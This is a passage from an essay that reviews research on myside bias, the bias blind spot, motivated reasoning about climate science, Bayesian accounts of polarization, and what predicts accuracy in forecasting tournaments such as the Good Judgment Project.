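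Among Perkins's university students, bias seemed to grow with intelligence. In Toplak and Stanovich's own study of listing reasons, the imbalance in people's lists was unrelated to ability. The results may differ because Toplak and Stanovich asked for arguments both for and against, while Perkins left it to the students to think of the other side.

Most of this research used university students, whose scores cover a narrow range. This makes correlations look weaker, so the results do not establish that ability makes no difference across the whole population. How biased someone is seems to depend more on the belief than on the person. According to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*, Toplak and Stanovich concluded that some beliefs produce more bias than others, and that people do not divide neatly into the biased and the unbiased. They also found less bias among students who had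 spent longer at university. If they are right about beliefs, a person's fairness about school funding does little to predict how they will handle a risk they have built a career on.

### Biases that ability does reduce

More intelligent people are better at setting their opinions aside when they know they have to. Consider this argument: all things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. People who reject the argument because they dislike its conclusion show belief bias, and more intelligent people show less of it. Stanovich, West and Toplak point out that such tasks explicitly tell people to assume the premises are true. Ability then helps people ignore what they know about cigarettes. The car problem contains no such instruction, and people rarely get one outside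 a courtroom.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested 404 Canadians and Americans for six biases and measured their reasoning ability with ten verbal and visual questions. People who scored higher on reasoning showed less belief bias, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and anchoring (letting an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it). Ability made no detectable difference to the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone), the halo effect (letting one good quality improve one's opinion of the rest) or self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure).

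The evidence on anchoring and outcome bias is inconsistent. Stanovich and West (2008) found anchoring unrelated to ability in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article by Stanovich's group, also lists outcome bias as largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Mandel and colleagues used the same design but found that both biases shrank as ability increased. The absence of a warning therefore does not fully explain when ability fails to help, although it plausibly helps explain myside bias.

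### The bias blind spot

A person who knew they were prone to myside bias could at least ask themselves for opposing reasons, as Perkins's team asked its participants. But people tend to think biases affect others more than themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) briefly described well-known biases to people and asked how susceptible they and the average person were to each. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary, people rated themselves as less susceptible than the average person to every bias. This gap was larger among people with higher college admission scores and greater cognitive reflection, but they generally did no better than others on tests of the biases.

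This finding was about the blind spot, and the popular claim that clever people are more biased goes too far. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* objected when the magazine reported the finding that way, noting that West, Meserve and Stanovich had themselves written that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability.

The 2012 study relied on participants to report their own admission scores, which able or boastful people might misremember in their favour. Mandel and colleagues used a test instead, in one experiment with 653 people and another with the 404 described above. In both, ability correlated at 0.20 with the size of the blind spot, a small effect that accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Able people in the first experiment rated themselves as less biased, while those in the second rated themselves much as everyone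 else did but rated other people as more biased. In the second experiment, able people's lower susceptibility to belief bias, outcome bias and anchoring did not explain their larger blind spots for any of those biases.

Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants rate the average person just after reading that people in general show a certain bias, so they may only be repeating what the researchers told them. They learn much less about themselves from that description. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, compared with 50% for themselves, and self-ratings also varied more. This could explain much of the blind spot without vanity. It does not justify able people's confidence, however, because those who rated themselves as less biased than average were mostly unjustified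 in doing so.

### Arguing alone and in groups

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed an evolutionary explanation for one-sided reasoning. According to their argumentative theory, which *Natural born arguers* summarizes, the main function of reasoning is to argue. People produce reasons to persuade others, and they examine other people's reasons so that they are harder to mislead.

On this theory, someone reasoning alone will mostly find support for what they already think. They will also settle for weak reasons, because in a conversation other people would raise the objections. Greater ability would then give them more reasons of the same kind, as it did for Perkins's university students. A group should do better if its members disagree and want the right answer, since each member can make their own case and criticize the others'. If everyone already agrees, nobody raises objections,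 and discussion may only make them more confident.

Supporters of the theory point to logic puzzles that most people fail alone but most groups solve after talking. A member who has the answer can usually show the others why it is right. No one can show a group the right answer about the chance of human extinction in this way, so its members may exchange good arguments for a long time without learning who was right.

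The main objection is that reasoning also helps people in private, for example when they plan a journey or choose a job, so its purpose may not be persuasion. One of Perkins's experiments supports this. He recruited 39 adults who were in the middle of a major personal decision and had them write about it. On average, they gave 4.7 reasons for the side they preferred and 4.0 for the other. On the nuclear freeze, the same people gave 2.5 and 1.4. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people who are still torn have no position to defend yet. That seems right, but then one-sidedness may depend more on having taken a position than on what reasoning evolved to do.

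### Open-mindedness and curiosity

Perhaps a disposition, rather than ability, makes people fair. The leading candidate is actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to postpone a conclusion. In *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2024), this disposition predicted accuracy on reasoning problems better than cognitive reflection did.

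Open-mindedness may also help people judge disputed facts. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, surveyed about 680 Americans, and those who scored higher on open-mindedness were better at telling true conspiracies from false ones that investigators had examined for years (a correlation of 0.36). Open-minded people tended to be liberal, so to check that the questionnaire was not just measuring politics, the researchers included dubious claims that appeal to liberals, such as that Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt on his life in July 2024. Liberals were more likely to believe this claim, but open-minded people were less likely to. A survey cannot show, however, that open-mindedness caused the better judgment.

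The questionnaire's wording may partly explain why it doesn't predict who avoids myside bias. Older versions asked whether people should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence, without naming any belief. In their earlier paper, Stanovich and Toplak suggest that a secular person reads this and thinks of something trivial, like a preference for Pepsi over Coke, whereas a religious person thinks of God. The secular person then scores higher without showing any willingness to give up a belief that matters to them. People who score well also have a slightly larger bias blind spot, by Mandel and colleagues' measure.

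PoliSciData's *Why More Open-Minded Thinking Can Deepen Climate Change Polarization* summarizes a research note which found that Americans with higher open-mindedness scores were more sharply divided over whether humans cause climate change. This counts against the hope that open-minded people will converge. It need not mean that open-minded people on both sides moved away from the evidence, because the gap would also widen if one side moved towards it and the other stayed where it was.

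Studies disagree on whether people with more intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, show less myside bias. *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022) reports work by Shauna Bowes and colleagues in which humbler people showed less political bias. *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025), a conference poster on three studies, reports more myside bias among people who were humble, open-minded and fond of thinking. These people also judged arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that they favoured their side because they had already thought it through.

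That is possible, and it exposes a weakness in measuring bias by lopsidedness. Someone who has weighed the arguments and reached a sound conclusion will rate one side higher, and so will someone who never considered the other side. Researchers can tell these two people apart by checking who is right when the question has a known answer, but with a speculative risk they would have to look at how each person reached their view.

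Kahan has proposed a different trait, science curiosity, which is the tendency to seek out scientific information for pleasure. In a 2017 study he led, liberals and conservatives with more science curiosity were no further apart on climate change than those with less, and more curious people were more willing to choose a news story that went against their politics. The second finding concerns which evidence people choose to see, not whether they judge it fairly.

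Brand and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested more directly what people can do by having them write arguments for the side they opposed. Writers passed if that side's supporters agreed with their arguments at least as much as with arguments by fellow supporters. Many passed on all three topics, and those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

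## Climate change and other disputed science

Surveys suggested that able people are the most divided on contested questions before anyone tested the idea with the gun-control table. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also took a test of basic science (true or false: electrons are smaller than atoms) and attempted fourteen mathematical problems, one much like the drill and hammer puzzle. The researchers combined the two scores for most of their analysis, so their measure of ability partly reflects knowledge.

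People with higher scores for science literacy and numeracy worried very slightly less about climate change. They should have worried more if people underrate climate change because they can't follow the science. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. According to a post by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, people who were less concerned got 12.6 out of 22 questions right on average, and people who were more concerned got 12.3.

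Values mattered far more. The researchers used two questionnaires to identify "hierarchical individualists", who favour traditional authority and dislike collective interference with it, and "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective provision. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. Political party and ideology alone would have predicted a smaller difference.

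This gap was wider among people with higher scores. Egalitarian communitarians who scored higher were more concerned about the climate (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists who scored higher were less concerned (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way. But test scores account for less than 2% of the variation in climate concern within either group, and the groups were already far apart among people with low scores. So the survey is good evidence that greater ability doesn't bring the groups together, but much weaker evidence that ability is an important cause of their disagreement.

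Kahan and colleagues attributed the pattern to identity protection. They called this their best provisional understanding and said it needed experimental testing. The gun-control study began that testing a year later.

### Which topics divide educated people

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics. They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, which recorded people's general education, whether they had studied science at school and college, and their scores on a science test. None of these is a pure measure of reasoning ability. The table shows where the gap between liberals and conservatives was clearly wider among people who scored higher on each measure:

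| Topic | General education | Science education | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Human evolution | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| The Big Bang | Wider | Wider | No clear change |
| Climate change | No clear change | Wider | Wider |
| Nanotechnology | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Genetically modified food | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

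The climate result comes from only 141 people, though it agrees with Kahan's much larger survey. About 830 people answered the questions on each of the last two topics, so a modest widening there could have gone undetected.

People argued about nanotechnology and modified food at the time, but liberals and conservatives had not taken opposite sides. Religious fundamentalists saw nanotechnology less favourably than other people, but education didn't widen that gap. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that some religious groups had taken a position on nanotechnology but hadn't publicised it enough for most members to know. Educated people may simply be better informed about what their side thinks. If so, a new and uncertain technology need not divide able people until political or religious groups take sides on it.

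Drummond and Fischhoff also consider overconfidence as an explanation. If education raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge, educated people on both sides will take more extreme positions without being better at defending them. Earlier surveys had found that the gap between the two sides also widens among people who merely think they know a lot about science, and skill at finding arguments would not explain that.

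The survey questions on evolution and the Big Bang were poor because they gave people no way to distinguish what scientists think from what they themselves believe. A well-educated creationist may know the scientific answer and decline to give it.

The pattern is also less common than famous controversies suggest. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, by Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, examined a wide range of contentious scientific issues and found surprisingly little disagreement between the parties on most of them, and only weak evidence that ability made such disagreement worse.

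### Why a wider gap is not proof of bias

Able people can disagree more with one another than other people do and still be closer to the truth on average. For example, *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research on climate change in which highly educated people were less likely to reject the scientific consensus, even though their beliefs were the most closely linked to ideology. Similarly, in Drummond and Fischhoff's data, people with higher science literacy were more likely to accept the scientific view of evolution and the Big Bang.

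People with strong reasoning ability on opposite sides of a dispute may also be getting different information. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* reports a COVID-19 survey in which Americans with higher ability held fewer misperceptions, whichever party they strongly supported, but the improvement was smaller among Republicans. When the researchers accounted for which media people trusted, party no longer changed the relationship between ability and misperceptions, but it still changed the relationship between ability and how risky people thought the disease was. The result for perceived risk matters here because speculative risks call for the same kind of judgment.

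A more general explanation is that better reasoners rely more on their prior beliefs (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020, *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*). Democrats and Republicans differ in their factual beliefs as well as their loyalties, so an experimenter who changes the evidence to favour the other party also makes it conflict with what participants already believed.

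Relying on prior beliefs is often correct. Suppose a source is equally likely to be always right or to answer by flipping a coin, and it denies some claim. A reader who had given the claim an 80% chance of being true should now think there is about a 29% chance that the source is always right. A reader who had given the claim a 20% chance should put that figure at about 62%.

For the first reader, a perfect source had only a 20% chance of denying the claim, since it would do so only if the claim were false. A coin-flipping source had a 50% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weighs one possibility against the other:

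First reader: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 29%

Second reader: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 62%

Both readers started with the same doubts about the source, saw the same message and reasoned correctly, but one now trusts the source twice as much as the other. A third reader who hadn't thought about the source's reliability would have kept their trust in it at 50%. In an experiment that asked people to rate the source, this careless reader would look more fair-minded than the two careful readers, who would look polarized.

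The readers have not moved apart on the claim itself. Both now find it less likely, and the odds each gives it have fallen by a factor of three. But their different levels of trust affect what they learn next. Suppose the same source denies a second, unrelated claim that both readers had thought exactly as likely as not:

| | Reader who began at 80% | Reader who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source after the first denial | 29% | 62% |
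| Belief in the first claim after the denial | 57% | 8% |
| Belief in the second claim after its denial | 36% | 19% |

Two people who used to agree about something can come to disagree without either making a mistake. People who disagree about one scientific question may come to disagree about others in the same way, because they believe different scientists, newspapers or forecasters.

The example shows only that researchers can't infer bias from the difference in trust, because they would see the same difference between two people who wanted only the truth. It doesn't show that anyone's opinions are sound. If the first reader got to 80% through loyalty to a party, correct reasoning from that starting point will carry the error into new questions.

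In three studies, Tappin and colleagues measured people's prior factual beliefs and allowed for them statistically. Political identity still influenced how people judged evidence, but they found no sign that this influence was stronger among able people. The influence of prior beliefs was stronger among them, fairly consistently. (Stagnaro and colleagues' replication of the gun-control experiment found no such difference for prior beliefs either, so this part of the explanation may depend on the task.)

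### Time to think

Surveys compare people of different reasoning ability, who also differ in what they know and read. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) instead took similar people and limited how much some of them could think. In two experiments, Americans rated their agreement with six short arguments, some supporting the scientific view of climate change and some opposing it. Half the participants had unlimited time. The others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read it.

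The effect of having more time to think depended on whether participants already accepted human-caused climate change. With more time, participants who accepted it agreed about 8 points less with arguments against climate science, while those who did not accept it agreed 10 to 13 points more. If people think in order to protect their party, more time should have increased Republicans' agreement with these arguments and reduced Democrats' agreement, but this pattern was not detectable in either experiment (p = 0.77 and 0.79).

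The researchers could separate party from belief because the two overlap only moderately. Most of the Republicans in their samples believed that humans cause climate change. When given time to think, these Republicans moved away from the opposing arguments, while Republicans who denied climate change moved towards those arguments.

Extra time made no difference to how people rated arguments that supported climate science. Bago and colleagues suspect that participants had already heard those arguments and formed opinions of them. In a further survey of 4,733 people, thinking time had strengthened the effect of prior beliefs on ratings more when an argument was less familiar. Most people have not heard most of the arguments about speculative risks, so prior beliefs may especially affect how they judge those arguments.

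Bago and colleagues think participants were probably trying to be accurate, because people also use prior beliefs in this way on questions nobody cares about. They accept that their results would look much the same if people had used the extra time to make excuses for what they already believed. Against that explanation, they argue that people who were making excuses would defend familiar positions more vigorously than unfamiliar ones. This argument is not very convincing, because someone with a ready-made answer to a familiar argument doesn't need extra time to defend against it. Whatever their motive, people who denied climate change moved further from the truth when they spent more time thinking.

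The same three researchers who proposed the prior-belief explanation also tried to remove the doubt about sources altogether. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), they gave 501 Americans sixteen political statements, half of them flattering to each party, and asked how likely each was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew would be correct two times in three. Later they judged the statements again. Because the reliability of the signal was known, the researchers could calculate what each person ought to believe. Someone who began at 60% and saw "true", for example, should go to 75%:

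(0.6 × 2/3) ÷ (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

People with higher cognitive reflection generally ended up closer to the correct figure. The correlation was modest (0.20) for errors measured as differences, and too weak to be sure of for errors measured as ratios. Low scorers responded too little to signals that suited their party and too much to signals that did not. High scorers responded more to the first kind and less to the second, which looks like greater bias, but they were nearer to the right answer on both.

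The experiment shows that able people can combine evidence fairly well when they are told how reliable it is. It does not test whether they can judge reliability themselves, which is the hardest part of assessing real evidence. No one tells them in advance that a climate study or an argument about AI has a two-in-three chance of being right.

### Two climate tables for every reader

*Motivated reasoning about climate change*, the 2024 article by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, reports two British experiments with tables like the one about gun control. The tables compared carbon dioxide emissions in cities with and without strict rules on them. Each participant saw two tables, one showing that the rules reduced emissions and one showing that they increased them, and rated on a six-point scale what each table showed. Using both tables let the researchers measure how far each person leaned towards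 one conclusion, which is impossible with only one table.

People leaned slightly towards the conclusion that suited their attitude to the rules. The correlation was 0.09 in the first experiment (556 participants) and 0.11 in the second (1,198 participants). Political orientation was not related to the bias in either experiment, perhaps because these rules divide the British less clearly along political lines.

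The first experiment did not settle whether numeracy changes the bias. More numerate people leaned somewhat further towards their own attitude, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.073), and an analysis comparing the evidence for and against an effect favoured neither. In the second experiment, which the researchers had registered in advance, the estimated difference was almost zero, and the same analysis gave moderate support for no effect. However, the bias was small to begin with, so numeracy had little to amplify.

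More numerate people were also less likely to give both tables the same reading, a mistake many people made whatever they thought about the rules. Hutmacher and colleagues call this a reduction in "absolute bias", but the measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, so it is better understood as a measure of accuracy. Even so, only 44% to 58% of participants read any given table correctly.

### Looking harder at unwelcome arguments

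The reader who distrusted the source in the earlier example could not have known in advance which way the evidence would shift their view. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further, arguing that people who care only about accuracy can sometimes predict that their views will diverge and still be reasoning well.

People tend to search harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with, which psychologists usually take as a symptom of bias. Dorst points out that such a search gives lopsided evidence, because a reader who finds a flaw knows the argument is bad, but one who finds nothing can't be sure it is good. He compares this to trying to think of a word that fits a string of letters with gaps, where someone who doesn't find a word may have missed it.

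Lopsided evidence isn't enough to produce a predictable drift. Suppose half of all arguments contain a flaw, and a search finds half of the flaws that exist. A quarter of searches then succeed, and the reader becomes certain that there is a flaw. In the other three quarters, the chance of a flaw falls to one in three. The average is still 50%, where it started:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%

Dorst's further point is that someone who finds nothing may not know how suspicious to be. A real flaw that the reader can't quite identify may still leave a justified feeling that something is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is reasonable to stay at 67% when there is a hidden flaw and to drop to 33% when the argument is sound. The average becomes:

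0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 67% + 0.5 × 33% ≈ 58%

The reader can now expect to end up more suspicious. The search is still worthwhile because it lowers the reader's expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.08. If two people each examine the other side's arguments in this way, their views will tend to diverge. Dorst thinks it is reasonable for them to choose those arguments, because if your own view is right, the flaws are most likely to be there.

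The example works only if readers can't tell which of the two middle states they are in. Anyone who noticed that their confidence was exactly 67% could infer that there was a hidden flaw and go straight to 100%. Dorst builds this uncertainty into his account, and nobody can read their own hunches that precisely. But one can object that a rational person who knows about the drift should correct for it, for example by examining their own side's arguments equally hard or by allowing for the fact that they haven't. Someone who understands the problem and still checks only one side starts to look as if they prefer the result.

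Dorst's account does not imply that greater ability always leads to more drift. A reader who found every flaw would not drift at all, since finding none would prove the argument sound. People often dispute flaws in arguments about speculative risks even after someone has pointed them out, which makes Dorst's mechanism plausible there. These disputes also make it hard for an observer to tell whether able people have drifted apart through this mechanism or because of what they wanted to find.

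### The news quiz in three countries

Cefala and colleagues gave a news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK, with roughly equal numbers from each country. It had sixteen questions: four each on immigration, climate change and science, two on inequality and two on neutral subjects. On every disputed topic, the correct answers were split equally between those that suited one side and those that suited the other. For instance, British participants were asked whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the UK population. The correct answer is no, which is unwelcome to someone opposed to immigration. Participants could earn one euro or one pound for a correct answer.

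To measure ability, the researchers used twelve puzzles from Raven's matrices, also paying for correct answers, and recorded education on a five-level scale. At the end, they surveyed participants on which side, if any, they took on each topic.

The researchers began from a simple model of a reader who wants to be right but also wants the answer to be agreeable. A correct answer that suits the reader is worth 1. A correct answer that doesn't is worth 1 − v, where v is the strength of the reader's preference, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. By making an effort, the reader can raise the chance of being right, q, above 50%. Effort costs able people less. Since half the correct answers are welcome, a reader who makes the effort and goes by the result can expect:

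½ × q + ½ × q × (1 − v) − cost of effort

The alternative is to make no effort and always pick the agreeable answer. This is worth ½, because the agreeable answer is correct half the time.

Suppose that a reader either works hard or makes no effort, that working hard makes the reader right 80% of the time, and that v is 0.4. Effort is then worth 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64 before subtracting its burden, compared with 0.5 for no effort, so it is worthwhile if the burden is less than 0.14. An able reader with a burden of 0.10 does the work and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the truth is welcome. A less able reader with a burden of 0.20 doesn't do the work and is right exactly when the truth is welcome. But if the able reader has a stronger preference, with v at 0.6, effort is worth only 0.56 before subtracting its burden, so the able reader doesn't do the work either and becomes as biased as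 the less able one.

Under this model, greater ability should improve accuracy, even when the correct answer is unwelcome, and reduce bias, as long as more able people don't hold stronger preferences. The data supported only the prediction about accuracy. The main analysis covers 3,227 people and excludes anyone who took less than ten minutes or more than two hours. Each extra point on the Raven test was associated with 1.1 more percentage points of correct answers, and each additional level of education with 1.8 more. The gains were about the same when the correct answer went against the person's own views (1.1 and 1.6 points).

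People were right 40.5% of the time when the truth was unwelcome and 18 percentage points more often when it was welcome. This bias hardly varied with Raven score, and there was only weak evidence that education reduced it.

The table shows, for each topic, how many percentage points the gap grew or shrank with each step up in ability. Asterisks mark the results that are unlikely to be chance:

| Topic | Per point on the Raven test | Per level of education |
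|---|---|---|
| Science and public health | +0.7 | +4.1* |
| Climate change | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Immigration | +0.4 | −4.5* |
| Inequality | −1.4* | −0.3 |

Education increased bias about science by almost exactly as much as it reduced bias about immigration. The researchers suggested that able people held stronger opinions about science, which fits their model, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They also measured each person's bias on a topic as the difference between at most two pairs of questions, so the choice of questions could have greatly affected the result.

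"Bias about science" here can mean favoring experts as well as rejecting them, because half the correct answers on that topic supported the mainstream expert view and half went against it. Educated people who trusted experts could therefore show bias by rejecting a true story that made the experts look wrong. Experts may also be prone to this when a finding embarrasses their field.

When participants took the quiz again, the report they saw on each answer was right 75% of the time, while their own answers had been right about half the time. Copying every report would have raised their average score from 8.1 to about 12 out of 16, but they changed only 31% of the answers the report contradicted and averaged 9.3. They were 3.6 percentage points more likely to change an answer when the report suited their views. People who scored higher on the Raven test revised more answers overall, which helped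 them, while people who overestimated their quiz score by a larger margin revised fewer.

### Harder questions

The 18-point gap is much bigger than the bias of about 2 points that Angelucci and Prat estimated earlier with a considerably easier news quiz. Cefala and colleagues conclude that harder questions bring out more motivated reasoning, as their model predicts. If being right takes more effort, more people will decide not to make that effort and choose the answer they like.

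The evidence for this pattern is indirect. Besides difficulty, the two quizzes differed in their questions and participants. Earlier studies mostly sorted people by party, whereas Cefala and colleagues asked participants for their opinions on each topic. When they instead sorted participants by position on a left-right scale, they found less bias, so some of the difference between studies may come from how researchers decide which answers a person would welcome.

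If the pattern holds, speculative risks should be an extreme case. Suppose the best anyone can do on some question is to be right 55% of the time, and v is only 0.2. Effort is then worth 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, even before subtracting anything for the effort itself, which is less than the 0.5 a reader gets from choosing the agreeable answer. Able people would have no reason to behave differently from anyone else, because their ability wouldn't make them much more accurate on such a question. The quiz also paid for correct answers, while someone who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100 will probably never be rewarded for being right.

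This argument has limits, because the model applies to people who want a particular answer, and many people have no strong wish about how likely an obscure catastrophe is. The model also assumes a choice between true and false, whereas a forecaster who knows little can give a middling probability or a wide range. Finally, the paper does not separate wishes from prior beliefs. In an appendix version of the model, readers start out thinking that agreeable news is more likely to be true, and the main predictions are the same. Someone with weak evidence ought to rely more on what they already thought, so a hard question could produce a large gap between the two sides even if nobody cared which answer was right.

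In a better test, researchers would record people's prior beliefs, ask those same people easy and hard questions on the same topics, and then wait to see who was right.

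## Forecasting with feedback

Forecasting tournaments come close to that test. Participants state probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Most of these studies don't record which outcomes participants hope for, so they are more informative about accuracy than about bias.

### Political experts and simple rules

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting experts' predictions and waiting to see which came true, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions.

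In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each was. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields, mostly about the next one to five years. Tetlock compared their answers with simple rules, such as assuming that things would happen as often as they had in the past.

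Tetlock rejects the common summary of the result, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that specialists struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and had trouble beating predictions based on past frequencies for changes in leadership, policy and the economy. But they add that the study never showed specialists to be as bad as chance. Formal statistical models beat everyone, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

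Experts' accuracy varied with their thinking style. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, using "hedgehogs" for experts who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who combine many smaller ones. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes did better in their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs did worse in their own fields and worst of all on long-range questions there.

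In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock explained that a hedgehog with more knowledge uses it "very selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions". Kahan and colleagues made a similar claim about numerate people, although the hedgehogs' advantage was knowledge, not reasoning ability. Extreme predictions are expensive when they fail. Suppose a forecaster says 95% every time and is right 60% of the time. That is better than guessing, but the Brier score is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%:

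0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.36

Hedgehogs occasionally predict an unlikely event that others miss, but they also make a great many wrong predictions, such as a global depression or a nuclear attack by a developing country (Long Now Foundation, 2007, summarizing a talk by Tetlock). An expert with one big theory may therefore be worth consulting about a possible catastrophe, but the expert's confidence is a poor guide to how likely it is.

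### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services started a forecasting tournament for five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped to run, beat the other groups two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants.

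The project recruited people through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before starting. The agency chose the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts whenever they liked.

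The project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, which makes the score on a yes-or-no question double what it would be if only one outcome were counted. Someone who gave 75% to an event that happened would score (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. Someone who gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53 on these questions, and the average participant scored 0.30.

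Luck alone does not explain who did well. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The best 100 stayed ahead on the remaining questions, over most of two years, by an average of more than half a standard deviation.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
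| How often people updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection (two tests) | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |

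More intelligent people were slightly more accurate. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* remarks that intelligence "didn't steal the show". Combined scores on the intelligence tests had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen participants would be the better forecaster about 57% of the time.

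These figures probably understate how much ability matters in the wider population. Participants averaged 2.1 out of 3 on the standard test of cognitive reflection, about the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which left little room for their scores to differ. The numeracy test had only three questions, each of which 86% to 93% of people got right, so its low correlation is almost uninformative. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a later tournament.

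The advantage of intelligence shrank as the tournament went on. Raven scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Participants saw their scores throughout, and Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may partly offset differences in ability. If so, ability matters most where nobody has had practice, though only on questions that reasoning can help answer.

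Updating had the highest correlation in the table, but that link disappeared when Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, while the other links remained strong. Frequent updaters were keeping up with the news, which is a useful habit but doesn't require unusual foresight. A person who revises a forecast a week before a question closes knows things that nobody knew when it opened.

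Training and teamwork are the only entries in the table that clearly caused better forecasts, because only they involved random assignment. The training took about an hour, according to AI Impacts, and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Teams of about 15 people shared articles and criticized one another's reasoning on a website. Mellers and others (2014) had already reported these benefits, along with those of "tracking", which meant putting the top 2% of forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, together in elite teams.

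Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together predicted accuracy about as well as training and teamwork did (combined correlations of 0.31 and 0.34). Including forecast updating and time spent raised the correlation to 0.64. So a moderately able person who has an hour's training, works in a critical team and keeps following the news could easily do better than a brilliant person who forecasts only once.

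### Tests that take an hour

It takes 100 or more resolved questions to pick out the best 2% of forecasters reliably, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023). The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore been looking for quicker methods.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people recruited on Facebook about 103 minutes of reasoning tests and compared their scores with their accuracy on 15 forecasting questions. The correlation was about 0.7. A 17-minute selection of the tests had a correlation of 0.61. That selection included tests of cognitive reflection, numeracy and denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the full set of tests had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy.

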